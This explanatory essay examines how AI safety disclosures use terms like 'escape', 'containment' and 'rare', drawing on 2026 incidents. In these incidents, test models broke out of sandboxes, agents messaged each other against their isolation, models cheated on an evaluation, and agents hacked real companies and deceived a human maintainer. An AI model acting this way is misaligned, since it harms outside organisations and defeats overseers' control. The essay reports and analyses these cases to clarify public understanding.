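# Standard vocabulary for AI safety disclosures: would it help nonexpert readers?

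## What safety disclosures are and who reads them

A safety disclosure is any public document in which an AI developer or an outside tester reports a model's dangerous abilities, its misbehaviour, or an incident it took part in. AI companies first wrote these documents for engineers. Journalists, legislators and the public now read them too, or at least read about them, and some of the wording confuses them. "Escape" and "containment" have several meanings, "believed" may or may not be literal when it describes a computer program, and "rare" has no agreed frequency. One possible remedy is a standard vocabulary, in which each term has a single published meaning, but whether it would help nonexperts is an open question.

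A few technical terms come up in almost every disclosure. A model is a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. With the right tools, it can also run commands and use the web. Its weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with a copy of them can run it. Testers often put a model in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to limit what the model can reach. Safeguards are the measures a developer takes against harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or filtering out answers about weapons. Misalignment means that a model acts against what its developers or users intend. Misuse means that a model does what a user with bad intentions asks.

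### System cards, risk reports and incident reports

These documents developed from the model card, which a team at Google proposed in 2018 as a short text to accompany a model and tell its users what the model was for, what data went into it and how its makers had tested it. According to Google's *Model Cards* page, many of the original headings are still used across the industry, though Google has had to add new ones as models changed.

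*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) credits Meta with introducing the system card. Meta argued that risk arises in the whole product, including its data and interface, so a description of the model alone would miss it. The company has published 22 system cards, most of which explain to ordinary users how Facebook and Instagram rank what they see. OpenAI and Anthropic use the same name for a longer, far more technical document that they publish with a new model to report the model's tests, risks and safeguards. In AI safety, "system card" now nearly always means this technical document. Google still favours "model card", and Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes". These documents have no common structure, and Sidhpurwala and colleagues expect this to confuse anyone comparing products.

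A risk report has a wider scope than a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which the company withheld from general release largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, explains the difference. A risk report estimates the overall danger from all of the developer's models with all safeguards in place, while a system card covers one new model and how it changes that estimate. Anthropic publishes a system card with every major model but not always a new risk report, so a reader who wants the current overall estimate may need two documents with different dates.

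An incident report comes out when something has gone wrong, so it doesn't follow a release schedule. The developer, or sometimes an outside tester or the affected company, describes what a model did, how people noticed and what they have changed since. Many of the report's first readers will want to know who is to blame.

### How disclosures reach lawmakers and the press

Some of those readers are US senators. In September 2026, senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI about a breach of Hugging Face, a startup that hosts AI models for download (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported on a measure that would have the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforce disclosure requirements for certain AI companies.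 Under such a law, the wording of a disclosure could also matter legally.

Between those two events, on 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation, Consumer Reports and Common Cause wrote to the Senate's leaders to ask for binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). They complained that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models can do, and they pointed to recent incidents of "AI models escaping human oversight". They did not name the incidents or cite a document. From that phrase alone, a senator cannot tell whether a model broke through a barrier, used a connection that somebody had left open, or merely acted while nobody was watching, though the original reports may well have been clearer.

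The length of the documents makes this kind of second-hand reading hard to avoid. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview, dated 7 April 2026, has 245 numbered pages and would take a little over eight hours to read at two minutes a page. The account of the model's reckless actions, which includes a much-discussed sandbox test, doesn't start until page 54. A reporter on deadline will go to the abstract, the company's blog or another reporter. Most people who know anything about the card probably learned it from a headline, a post or a colleague's summary.

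### What user studies found

Research on how nonexperts cope with model documentation has mostly used texts much shorter than a modern system card. In *Interactive Model Cards*, Crisan, Drouhard and colleagues (2022) began by showing ten experts in machine learning, language technology and AI ethics a standard model card and two alternatives, and asking how an analyst without training in the field would cope. Six named technical language and jargon as a key failing, and all ten doubted that such an analyst would understand the card or know what to do with it. One described "accuracy", "precision" and "recall", the usual scores for a model of this type, as terms of art, which are words with a special meaning within a profession. Another had students who needed a cheat sheet for these terms.

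Those were experts' guesses about other people. Crisan and colleagues then recruited 20 analysts who used such models at work but had no university training in machine learning, statistics or computer science. The analysts read the standard card for a model that sorts sentences by whether their tone is positive or negative. Almost half could not say what the model did, and three of those who got it right were unsure of their answer. Jargon was part of the problem, but the relevant facts were also split between two cards, one for a base model and one for the version adapted to the task.

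The analysts also tried a redesigned card with less jargon, a summary, warnings and interactive examples, and 18 of the 20 found it easier to read. Sixteen credited the visual and interactive elements, 15 the chance to add their own examples, and 13 the layout. Only six mentioned the language. Based on these figures, a standard vocabulary looks like a minor improvement. But the figures probably understate the harm that wording does, because people complain about words they don't know but seldom notice when they have misunderstood one.

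Bracamonte, Pape and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness and Information Quality Perception of an AI Model Card*, gave nonexperts shorter and longer versions of a model card. According to the summary by Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) in *Impact Assessment Card*, readers judged the longer versions less understandable, while the short version slightly lowered their trust in the AI. A small loss of trust is not necessarily a fault in a safety document, since a reader who understands the risks perhaps ought to trust the model a little less. But it gives a company a mild commercial reason to prefer the long version.

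Bogucka and colleagues tested whether people could use a disclosure, which is harder than judging it understandable. Their 235 participants were AI developers, compliance specialists and members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each wrote an email supporting or opposing a proposed AI system, using either a full impact assessment report or a short card in plain terms. All three groups worked faster and wrote better emails with the card. This is the best evidence so far that the form of a disclosure changes what laypeople can do with it. But the card differed from the report in length, layout and wording, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the wording.

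A short text can still be hard to read. *The Creation and Analysis of Government AI Transparency Statements in Australia* (2026) scored 101 official statements with the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates the years of schooling a reader needs from sentence length and syllables per word. The statements were about a tenth as long as a typical privacy policy but almost exactly as hard to read, requiring roughly 14 years of schooling, or two years of university. The formula does not measure ambiguity, which matters for AI disclosures. "Escape" has two syllables and "rare" has one, so a sentence built on such words can score as easy to read even if it has several possible meanings.

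Policy readers have even less patience. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists between February and April 2026. All the policy specialists wanted clear takeaways, because policymakers have no time to piece together technical results. The researchers built a summary view for regulators and nontechnical readers. Where the technical view lists missing settings, the summary view has the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." Early comments from interviewees were favourable, but the researchers have yet to test the view systematically with readers. Rewording also cannot supply information that is missing from the public record. Reuel and colleagues checked 635 benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers report scores, against a list of 28 items that a reader might need. For the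 median benchmark, the public record covered about 11% of the list.

Rewriting a disclosure in plain language can also change its meaning. Brooks, Huang and Mace (2024), in *AI Model Cards for a Policy Audience*, called existing cards potentially "largely inscrutable for laypeople" and proposed a separate kind for legislators. To demonstrate, they rewrote a few lines from Meta's card for its Llama 3.1 model in everyday language. Their version is easier to follow, but it leaves out the amount of training data and adds that people do not manually monitor the training process, a claim that is not in the lines they quote. Specialists made these changes while trying to help readers, so a headline writer could make similar ones.

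### Ambiguity, vagueness and controlled vocabularies

A word can be unclear because it is ambiguous or because it is vague. An ambiguous word has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" does. A vague word has one meaning without a sharp boundary, as "tall" does, since nobody can name the height at which tallness begins. A writer can fix ambiguity by choosing one meaning and telling the reader which it is. Fixing vagueness requires setting a cutoff, usually a number, and any cutoff will look a little arbitrary.

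One of the analysts whom Crisan and colleagues interviewed misunderstood the word "bias." In machine learning, "bias" can refer to how a model fits its data, and the analyst thought it meant only that, not discrimination against people. The analyst made this mistake because of a little technical knowledge, so a complete layperson might have read the word correctly.

Developers' own documents contain the same fault. Anthropic has two definitions of "catastrophic risk". In its voluntary policy on severe risks, the term means the very worst harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. For regulatory purposes, it also includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. An accident that killed 60 people would meet the regulatory definition but fall far short of the voluntary one. Anthropic explains this in a footnote on page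 16 of the Mythos Preview card, two pages after the statement that "catastrophic risks remain low".

The card also uses a vague threshold, which concerns models that can "significantly help" people build new kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic admits that, read very literally, the phrase already covers Mythos Preview and many other models, because they make such people more productive in a general way. The company meant a much bigger step, like constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the wording.

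Three kinds of words cause trouble in disclosures. Words for events, such as "escape", "breakout" and "containment", describe what happened, and their usual fault is ambiguity. Words for probability, such as "likely", "rare" and "very low but not negligible", express frequency or probability, and they are mostly vague. Words for mental states, such as "believed", "wanted" and "deliberately", are harder to classify because people disagree about whether they apply to a model. These kinds of words often appear together. In a single sentence of the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reports "rare instances" of its models "taking clearly disallowed actions" and, more rarely still, "seeming to deliberately obfuscate them". A reader has to work out what the models did, whether "deliberately" is literal, and what frequency "rare" means.

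A controlled vocabulary is a fixed list of terms, each with one published meaning, that authors must use. For example, the calibrated language of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) ties words such as "likely" to numerical ranges of probability. For AI, Brooks and colleagues wanted policy cards to favour terms defined in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, so a controlled vocabulary also needs an owner who will still maintain it after a change of government. Keeping to the listed terms removes ambiguity, but a term can still be vague unless its definition includes a threshold.

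## The different events called escape, breakout and containment failure

Between April and the autumn of 2026, four AI companies and a British government institute disclosed that models under test had reached people or computers outside the test. In nearly every case, someone either called the event an escape, a breakout or a containment failure, or explicitly denied that it was one. These terms make the events sound much more alike than they were.

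A model's weights sit on the developer's servers, where the model runs and produces text. Some of that text consists of commands, which a separate computer, the sandbox, carries out. When a model gets out of its sandbox, its commands begin to take effect on machines that the testers wanted to keep out of reach, but the model itself keeps running on the same servers.

These events differ in whether anybody told the model to get out, whether it defeated a barrier or used a route that was already open, what it reached, and what harm followed. It might reach another machine on the same network, the internet, another organisation's systems, or its own weights. Each of these factors can vary separately. A model can get through a real barrier and damage nothing, or use a connection that somebody left open and delete a company's records, and both happened in 2026. Where the route is unknown or irrelevant,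 "access outside the test" is a safer phrase than "escape" because it doesn't imply how the model got there.

### An escape on request

Anthropic disclosed the first of these cases in April, in its card for Claude Mythos Preview. During a test of the model's behaviour, a simulated user gave an earlier version of the model a secured sandbox computer and instructed it to try to escape and find a way to message the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access from a machine that was meant to reach only a few preset services, and sent the researcher an unexpected email. Without being asked, it also posted details of its method on several websites that were hard to find but technically public.

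Anthropic describes the event as "Leaking information as part of a requested sandbox escape". Because the escape was requested, the test is good evidence that the model could get out of the sandbox but poor evidence that it would try to without instructions. The leak was the model's publishing of information, which it did on its own initiative.

A reader can't tell whether the model's broad internet access went beyond the instruction or was simply the way to fulfil it. Anthropic lists the access among the "additional, more concerning actions" that followed the escape, but a model can hardly email somebody outside the sandbox without some kind of connection.

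In a footnote, Anthropic adds that the incident "does not demonstrate the model fully escaping containment". This might confuse a nonexpert who has just read that the model got out of a secure container. Anthropic has two boundaries in mind. The inner one is the sandbox, which the model got out of. The outer one surrounds the model's weights and the company's internal systems, and the model showed no ability to reach either. The footnote is consistent with the main text, but readers can see this only if they know about the outer boundary.

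### A barrier defeated

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability. The test environment had no direct connection to the internet, and nobody had asked the models to get out of it. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models had got online through a previously unknown software flaw and had then broken into Hugging Face to find material that would help them cheat on the test.

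In its technical report a month later, OpenAI listed what the models had taken from Hugging Face, including production credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. The models had also run code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and used accounts on several other services. Hugging Face had already published its own account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets but no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets.

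Hugging Face published that account on 16 July, five days before OpenAI's, when it didn't yet know whose model had attacked it. It called the event an "intrusion", as a company would after any break-in. Both descriptions are right, because the event was an escape for the organisation holding the model and an intrusion for the one it broke into. A reader who came across the two disclosures separately could take them for two events.

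"Escape" also suggests a single fugitive at a single moment, but this case involved many agents over several weeks. An agent is one running copy of a model, with tools and a task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by researchers from two outside organisations whom OpenAI allowed to examine its records, reports that roughly 1,200 agents communicated with one another and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had intended each agent to work alone. The attack took place in July, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first unintended internet access to 26 May, during a training run. One of the company's internal teams noticed some of this activity at the time.

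The agents first breached their isolation in May, when, according to OpenAI, they began leaving one another messages through a shared service. They did not have to defeat any safeguard, because they used access that the company had given them for another purpose. OpenAI had intended to isolate the agents from one another but had not fully done so. They forced their way out only later, in what became the year's clearest escape.

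OpenAI's technical report says that on 9 July two agents separately gained full control of the virtual machine around their sandbox, and that one of them then got past the company's network controls too. On these facts, the models left the sandbox in the strictest sense. Some readers doubt that the sandbox itself failed. Miner (2026), in *"The AI Escaped" Is Four Different Stories*, writes that "The sandbox walls held" and places the weakness in a trusted service outside them. That account fits OpenAI's first post fairly well, but it doesn't fit the technical report.

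OpenAI's July post doesn't contain the word "escape". In its August summary, the company wrote that its models had "circumvented controls designed to isolate them from the internet". This is clumsier than "escaped" but more informative, because the reader learns that there were controls, what they were for and that the models got round them. Anthropic, a competitor, wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped an isolated test environment".

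### A connection left open

Anthropic used that phrase while explaining why its own incidents were different. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for signs that a model had got online. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reported three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a contestant has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside testing firm, Irregular, had supplied the environments. The instructions stated that there was no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it available.

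Three models got into real companies' systems. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In July Anthropic reported that the model had extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In September it added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library of code. The package stayed there for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from one of those systems to get into a security company's database. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped after identifying the target as real. Anthropic tried to contact the affected organisations, and the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

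A fourth incident came to light in August. Anthropic disclosed in September that its first search had missed a set of test records, and that in January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into third-party systems after failing to abort its task. As in the earlier incidents, an environment from the same partner had been left open to the internet by mistake. The four incidents occurred across seven runs. A much wider search of roughly 481 million records found no others as serious.

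In July, Anthropic denied that Claude had tried to "exfiltrate itself or deliberately attempt to escape its test environment". It argued that OpenAI's models had exploited a new flaw, while Claude had used "an open path". In a post at the end of August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company said more bluntly that its models had no need to "hack out" of anything. The distinction is real, but it flatters Anthropic and would be little comfort to the business whose records Claude deleted. By September, Anthropic took a harsher view of its models' conduct, though it did not change its account of how they got online.

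The August post includes a definition, which is rarer. Anthropic says a sandbox escape happens when a model exploits "a flaw in our sandbox" to reach machines that the sandbox is meant to keep out of its reach. It treats sandbox misconfigurations as a separate category, which it had not always done. In April, its Mythos Preview card reported outside testing in which the model was good at exploiting "known vulnerabilities or misconfigurations to escape the sandbox". Exploiting a badly set control can therefore count as an escape under the April wording but not under the August wording.

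The choice of definition changes what a reader would conclude from the same evidence. Anthropic reported in August that it had checked recent tests run inside its own sandbox software and found no model breaking the boundary. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. The number of escapes is therefore zero under the August definition, but it might not be under the April usage. The August definition is also open to dispute, since most people would consider a wrong setting a flaw in the sandbox.

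Irregular's tests produced several of the year's other cases. OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August that during an exercise that should have been offline, one of its models had attacked a real website with the same address as a fictional target. The company stressed that this "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape". *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" for giving one of Meta's models access to the internet, from which it exploited a security flaw at another company. Willison (2026) also links to a report, with a headline about the "First Known Breakout by Google's AI", that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies during an Irregular test in May. The word "breakout" is accurate only if the test environment had restrictions for Gemini to bypass.

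Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all trace incidents to misconfigured environments from a single supplier, so these incidents are weaker evidence about the strength of sandboxes than the number of companies suggests. They are still alarming, because the models attacked real organisations once they were online. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguished configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from an exploited vulnerability at OpenAI. Meta was vaguer, telling Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies", which is hard to interpret when those instances were so different from each other.

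### Access granted on purpose

In the last of the four main cases, the testers had deliberately given the agents internet access. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, wanted to see what agents could do under the same conditions as a human attacker, including being able to download tools. It ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the 19 were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, so they were not all separate incidents.

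That agent tried to slip malicious code into a public open-source project. It posed online as several invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, a real person, to accept the code. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from this, although it acknowledges that some of the agent's actions had a limited effect outside the test.

AISI correctly states that this was "not a case of a model escaping its secure test environment". The agents went beyond their permission, but there was no technical barrier to stop them. OpenAI explains that the written instructions named the practice networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but didn't specify what the agents were allowed to do on the internet. AISI lists this omission among the possible causes.

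The word "sandbox" also had a different meaning here. AISI's sandbox separated the test from the institute's own internal systems, and AISI reports that no agent tried to get through it. In the exercises that Anthropic ran with Irregular, the important boundary was between the test and the internet. A statement that a model did or didn't leave its sandbox is therefore incomplete unless it says what the sandbox was meant to keep the model away from.

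### Which cases were escapes

| Case | Did anyone tell it to get out? | Did it defeat a barrier, or was the way open? | What did it reach? | What harm followed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sandbox test of Mythos Preview (disclosed April 2026) | Yes, a simulated user did | It defeated a barrier | The internet, but not its weights or Anthropic's internal systems | Anthropic reports no damage; details of the exploit went onto obscure public websites |
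| OpenAI and Hugging Face (July 2026) | No | The models defeated several barriers | The internet, Hugging Face's production systems, accounts on other services and OpenAI's own research network | Theft of credentials, private data and code; Hugging Face had to rebuild servers |
| Anthropic's four incidents in tests from Irregular (disclosed July and September 2026) | No | The internet was open by mistake | The internet and the systems of several outside organisations | Theft of data and credentials, deleted records, and malicious software on 15 systems |
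| AISI's test of Mythos 5 and other models (July 2026) | No | The internet was open on purpose | The internet, including real people and accounts | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code; AISI found no resulting real-world harm |

In everyday English, to escape is to get out of something that was holding you in. The OpenAI case is an escape however the word is interpreted, because the models got through a barrier and nobody had told them to. "Breakout" fits as well. The Mythos Preview test also fits, as long as it is called a "requested escape". Without "requested", a reader will assume that the model made the attempt on its own initiative.

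Anthropic's four incidents are harder to classify than the company's denial implies. People say a dog has escaped when it wanders out through an open gate, even if it didn't mean to get out. By that standard, a journalist can correctly write that Claude escaped. "Breakout" would be wrong because it implies force. "Escape" could still mislead, because many readers will picture a broken barrier and a deliberate attempt, both of which Anthropic denies. "Access outside the test" avoids those implications and loses little information.

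The word "escape" doesn't fit the AISI case at all. An employee who uses the office phone to defraud strangers has done something seriously wrong but has not escaped from the office. Yet AISI considered the case the clearest real-world sign of autonomy and deception it had seen without specific prompting. A reader who judges seriousness by the word "escape" would worry too little about it, and would probably worry most about the Mythos Preview test, the only one of the four cases in which no outside organisation was attacked.

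When the developers and testers deny an escape, they tend to add a qualifier. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had not been seen "fully escaping containment" and that Claude did not "deliberately" attempt to escape. OpenAI ruled out a "sophisticated" sandbox escape in the Irregular test. AISI wrote that its agent "did not directly escape". These qualifiers leave open whether there was a partial, accidental, crude or indirect escape. In some cases the same document contains the answer. Anthropic's "fully" refers to the outer boundary around the weights, and AISI's "directly" seems to add nothing, because AISI goes on to state that no agent tried to break out. But a legislator who reads only the denial cannot tell which qualifiers matter.

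Miner, who writes for school technology offices, found "escape" used even more broadly in two kinds of story outside these four cases. Pillar Security published a series called *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* about coding assistants that never left their sandboxes. The problems arose when trusted software outside the sandboxes acted on what the assistants had written. In November, Anthropic published "escape rates" from a controlled study with a honeypot, a decoy set up to see whether something will attack it. Those escapes were experimental results, unlike the escape in the OpenAI case, which was a break-in at another company.

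### The two meanings of "containment"

"Containment" can confuse readers because two professions use it differently. In AI safety, it means keeping a model within set limits, which developers need to do before anything goes wrong. In computer security, it means stopping an intrusion from spreading, which response teams do after they detect the intruder and before they clean up.

OpenAI used both senses of "contain" in its post of 21 July. Near the top, it wrote that Hugging Face had "detected and contained an AI agent that compromised their infrastructure". Further down, it promised to strengthen "the containment, monitoring, access controls, and evaluation practices" around its own models. Hugging Face had thus contained an intrusion by models that had got out of OpenAI's containment. A security engineer would see nothing odd in this, but a nonexpert may well find it contradictory or, worse,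 misunderstand it without realizing.

Hugging Face closed the flaws, removed the attacker's foothold, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. OpenAI's word for this was "contained", and the likely misreading is that Hugging Face had caught the agent and shut it in somewhere. Hugging Face couldn't have done that, because the model was running on OpenAI's servers, where Hugging Face had no control over it. Hugging Face's own disclosure uses the plainer phrase "detected and responded to an intrusion".

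OpenAI reports that the agents turned back to the company's own network from 13 to 19 July and gained administrator access to a research cluster on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI dates its "initial containment measures" to 20 July. Anyone who took "contained" to mean that the models were back under control would have dated the end of the episode several days too early.

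AISI's account could mislead readers in a similar way. The institute reports that it contained the incident "within roughly one hour of discovery", which is a good response time, but the agents had been active since 25 July, about three days before AISI discovered them on the 28th. AISI also uses the word in two other senses on the same page. It uses the AI safety sense when it writes that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries", and it means "limited" when it writes that some actions had real effects "in contained circumstances".

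"Containment failure" is ambiguous because "containment" can mean either keeping a model in or stopping an intrusion. In July, the term accurately described what happened at OpenAI's test environment, but it would have been false of Hugging Face's security team, which stopped the same agents that week. It is the easiest of the three terms to replace. Writers can use "isolation" for the first meaning, as OpenAI and Anthropic often do already, and "stopped the intrusion" for the second.

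### Reaching the internet and self-exfiltration

When AI safety researchers talk about a model escaping, many of them mean self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to a place its developer does not control. None of the disclosures describes this. Anthropic explicitly ruled it out for the three incidents it reported in July, and the Mythos Preview card does not report that the model could access its weights. OpenAI's list of what its agents took from Hugging Face includes credentials, data and source code, but no OpenAI model.

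These events differ mainly in who can stop the model. An agent that reaches the internet from a sandbox still depends on the developer's servers for every step, so it stops if the developer ends the run. This is more or less what OpenAI did. It stopped the tests and, apart from one version that it found later, had shut down the related family of research models by 23 July. Two days after that, it halted all training and use of the model mainly responsible. The harm to Hugging Face remained, and stolen credentials stay usable until somebody replaces them, but no model was continuing the attack.

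None of those steps would have affected a copy of the weights on somebody else's computers. Whoever held the copy could keep running it without the developer's monitoring or consent. Anthropic makes the same point in its footnote, where it calls access to the weights "necessary to operate fully independently of Anthropic". Access alone would not be sufficient, because a large model also needs a lot of expensive hardware, which someone would have to provide.

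The 2026 cases fall at different points between the two events. Anthropic says in a footnote that the Mythos Preview test involved no access to the weights or to any of the company's internal systems. OpenAI's agents did reach internal systems, gaining administrator rights over a cluster in the company's research network. OpenAI says the cluster supported its virtual machines and does not report that it held weights. Still, for readers mainly worried about self-exfiltration, this part of the incident probably matters more than the break-in at Hugging Face, because weights would have to leave from a developer's internal network.

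The vocabulary makes the distinction easy to miss. In computer security, to exfiltrate data is to take it out of a system without permission. Anthropic's July report denies that Claude exfiltrated itself, then a few paragraphs later describes Claude exfiltrating a company's credentials. OpenAI wrote in August that it was "quarantining" its research model's weights. The company was locking away its own copies, but the word could suggest that the weights had got loose. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face described the attack as having "self-migrating command-and-control staged on public services". Command-and-control is the channel through which an attacker sends orders to machines it has broken into. The channel moved from place to place, but a reader who had heard of self-exfiltration could reasonably think that the model did.

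## How the wording changes between disclosure and headline

Most people read about these events in a headline, which has room for about a dozen words. Three of the disclosures received enough coverage to compare the developer's wording with that of journalists, campaigners and legislators. The coverage is usually more dramatic than the original, though some of it understates the disclosure. Strong verbs like "broke out" do less harm than leaving out who asked for what, or attributing to a company something it didn't say.

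### Mythos Preview and "broke containment"

Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview calls the event a "requested sandbox escape", and a footnote adds that it does not show the model "fully escaping containment". Business Insider's headline said the model "broke containment during testing", which almost contradicts the footnote word for word. The article itself did mention that the model was instructed to break out. return2ozma copied the full headline in a post on the forum Lemmy, *Anthropic says its latest AI model is too powerful for public release*.

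Futurism handled the story similarly. Landymore's article, *Anthropic Warns That "Reckless" Claude Mythos Escaped a Sandbox Environment During Testing*, used the card's own term, "reckless", in its headline. The text below the headline gave a fair account, explaining that a simulated user had told the model to try to escape but that nobody had asked it to post details of the exploit on public websites. Landymore quoted Anthropic's footnote defining "reckless" but left out its caveat that the term is used loosely and isn't meant to imply anything about the model's reasoning.

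Future of Life Institute's *Mythos rattles Washington, Wall St., and Westminster*, a newsletter from a group that campaigns for tighter control of AI, left out the instruction altogether. The institute told more than 70,000 subscribers that the model had escaped, got online and emailed the researcher, "all unprompted". The simulated user had asked for both the escape and the message. The institute also left out the public posts, which the model did make on its own initiative.

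By July the test had become a single sentence of background. In Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) wrote that Mythos had escaped a sandbox "in order to email a researcher about a task". This wording also omits the instruction and makes the email the model's motive for escaping.

This omission matters most to readers who want to know whether people could lose control of such a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* urged policymakers to ask what the model will do with a difficult goal, some autonomy and "imperfectly enforced constraints". When a retelling leaves out the instruction to escape, the escape looks like evidence on that question, though it isn't. The model's unrequested posts are evidence, but the shortest retellings omit them.

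Some writers mentioned the instruction but still concluded too much from the test. *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, a popular explainer, cites it as evidence that Mythos escaping containment isn't just speculation. That is true of the sandbox, but escape from the larger boundary around the model's weights, which Anthropic's footnote was about, is still speculation. Other writers got the details wrong. The card mentions that the researcher was eating a sandwich in a park when the model's email arrived. *Everything You Need to Know About Claude Mythos*, a guide from the software vendor Vellum, says instead that the model was helping to plan an event and emailed a park's administration office to reserve space. The same guide describes the sandbox escape correctly, including the instruction.

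Other errors understated what the model did. AI Directory, a site that lists AI products, summarised a satirical Financial Times column about Rutherford Hall, a fictional communications adviser who helps Anthropic with its messaging. According to the summary, Hall insists that the model never left its closed test setting or got onto the internet. According to the card, the model did both, gaining "broad internet access". This mistake can be attributed only to AI Directory's summary, because a second-hand account of a fictional character's claims is not evidence that the Financial Times got the test wrong. On Lemmy, one commenter under return2ozma's post went further and insisted that the model "didn't break out of any sandbox". Perhaps the commenter distrusted the headline and overcorrected.

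### OpenAI and "went rogue"

OpenAI's first post about the Hugging Face break-in was titled "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation" and does not contain the words "escape" or "rogue". A day later, Deutsche Welle published a story by Fatimah (2026), *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, which attributes "went rogue" to OpenAI in the headline and the first sentence. Fatimah also wrote that, according to OpenAI, the agent had managed to "escape containment".

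Attributing "rogue" to OpenAI is a bigger problem than the metaphor itself. Readers can discount "rogue" as a journalist's word, but not if they think the company admitted its models went rogue. OpenAI had described its models as "hyperfocused" on the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for "a rather narrow testing goal". That describes models pursuing a goal far too hard, whereas "rogue" suggests they had turned against the people who set it.

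Kahn and Forlini's headline was closer to the facts. They wrote that the models had "secretly" broken out of a secure test environment to cheat. "Broke out" is right, and "cheat" is OpenAI's word, but nothing in the post suggests secrecy. OpenAI used the word "secret" once, for the information the models were looking for. "Escaped control", a much larger claim, appears only in the story's web address. They explain in the article that OpenAI was testing the models without their usual guardrails.

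Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), published the same day, is plainer. Its headline names the attacker and the victim without metaphor, and the story notes that OpenAI had intentionally reduced the safeguards. The headline is slightly wrong to blame one model, because OpenAI blamed a combination of models.

"Security incident" is the ordinary professional term, and Hugging Face used it in the title of its own disclosure. OpenAI used stronger language in the text of its post than in the title. It called the event "an unprecedented cyber incident", and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "significant". A security specialist who read the whole post would not have thought the event was minor.

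The disclosure's title, however, understated the event by leaving out that OpenAI's own models were the intruders. "Security incident" covers anything from a lost laptop to a national emergency, and "partner" makes the attacker's developer and the victim sound like collaborators. Constellation Research's *OpenAI details how its models went rogue, attacked Hugging Face* called the title "somewhat laughable". NeuronFeed's *OpenAI and Hugging Face reveal security incident during model evaluation* suggests that the title could also mislead. It reported that the incident happened while the companies "were conducting joint evaluation work", and that both detected it early, before any significant damage. There was no joint evaluation. The title is the most likely source of the mistake, since a hurried reader could take it to mean that the companies were working together when the incident happened.

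In a U.S. Senate letter (2026) dated 3 August, five senators used the stronger word, telling the administration that OpenAI models had "escaped their testing environment" and compromised another organisation's network "without any instructions to take those actions". Both statements are accurate, but the senators left out that the test had prompted the models to attempt advanced hacking and that OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. A reader might therefore think the models had started hacking during ordinary work.

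The influence of such wording is easy to overstate. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the incident as an example when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. Their draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed anything. They had therefore already written the bill, though the coverage may have helped them win support for it.

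### Anthropic and "broke out of its cage"

In its plainly titled July post about its own incidents, "Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations", Anthropic denied that Claude deliberately tried to escape. The next morning Fortune published Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, a story written with the Associated Press. The headline has the same fault as "went rogue" because it attributes to Anthropic a claim that the company had expressly rejected.

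The article below the headline doesn't mention a cage or a breakout. It also doesn't explain that a misunderstanding had left the internet connected, so a reader who finishes it still has no reason to doubt the headline. The article attributes to OpenAI the claim that its models "went rogue", then quotes the company's actual phrase, "significant security incident", in the next sentence.

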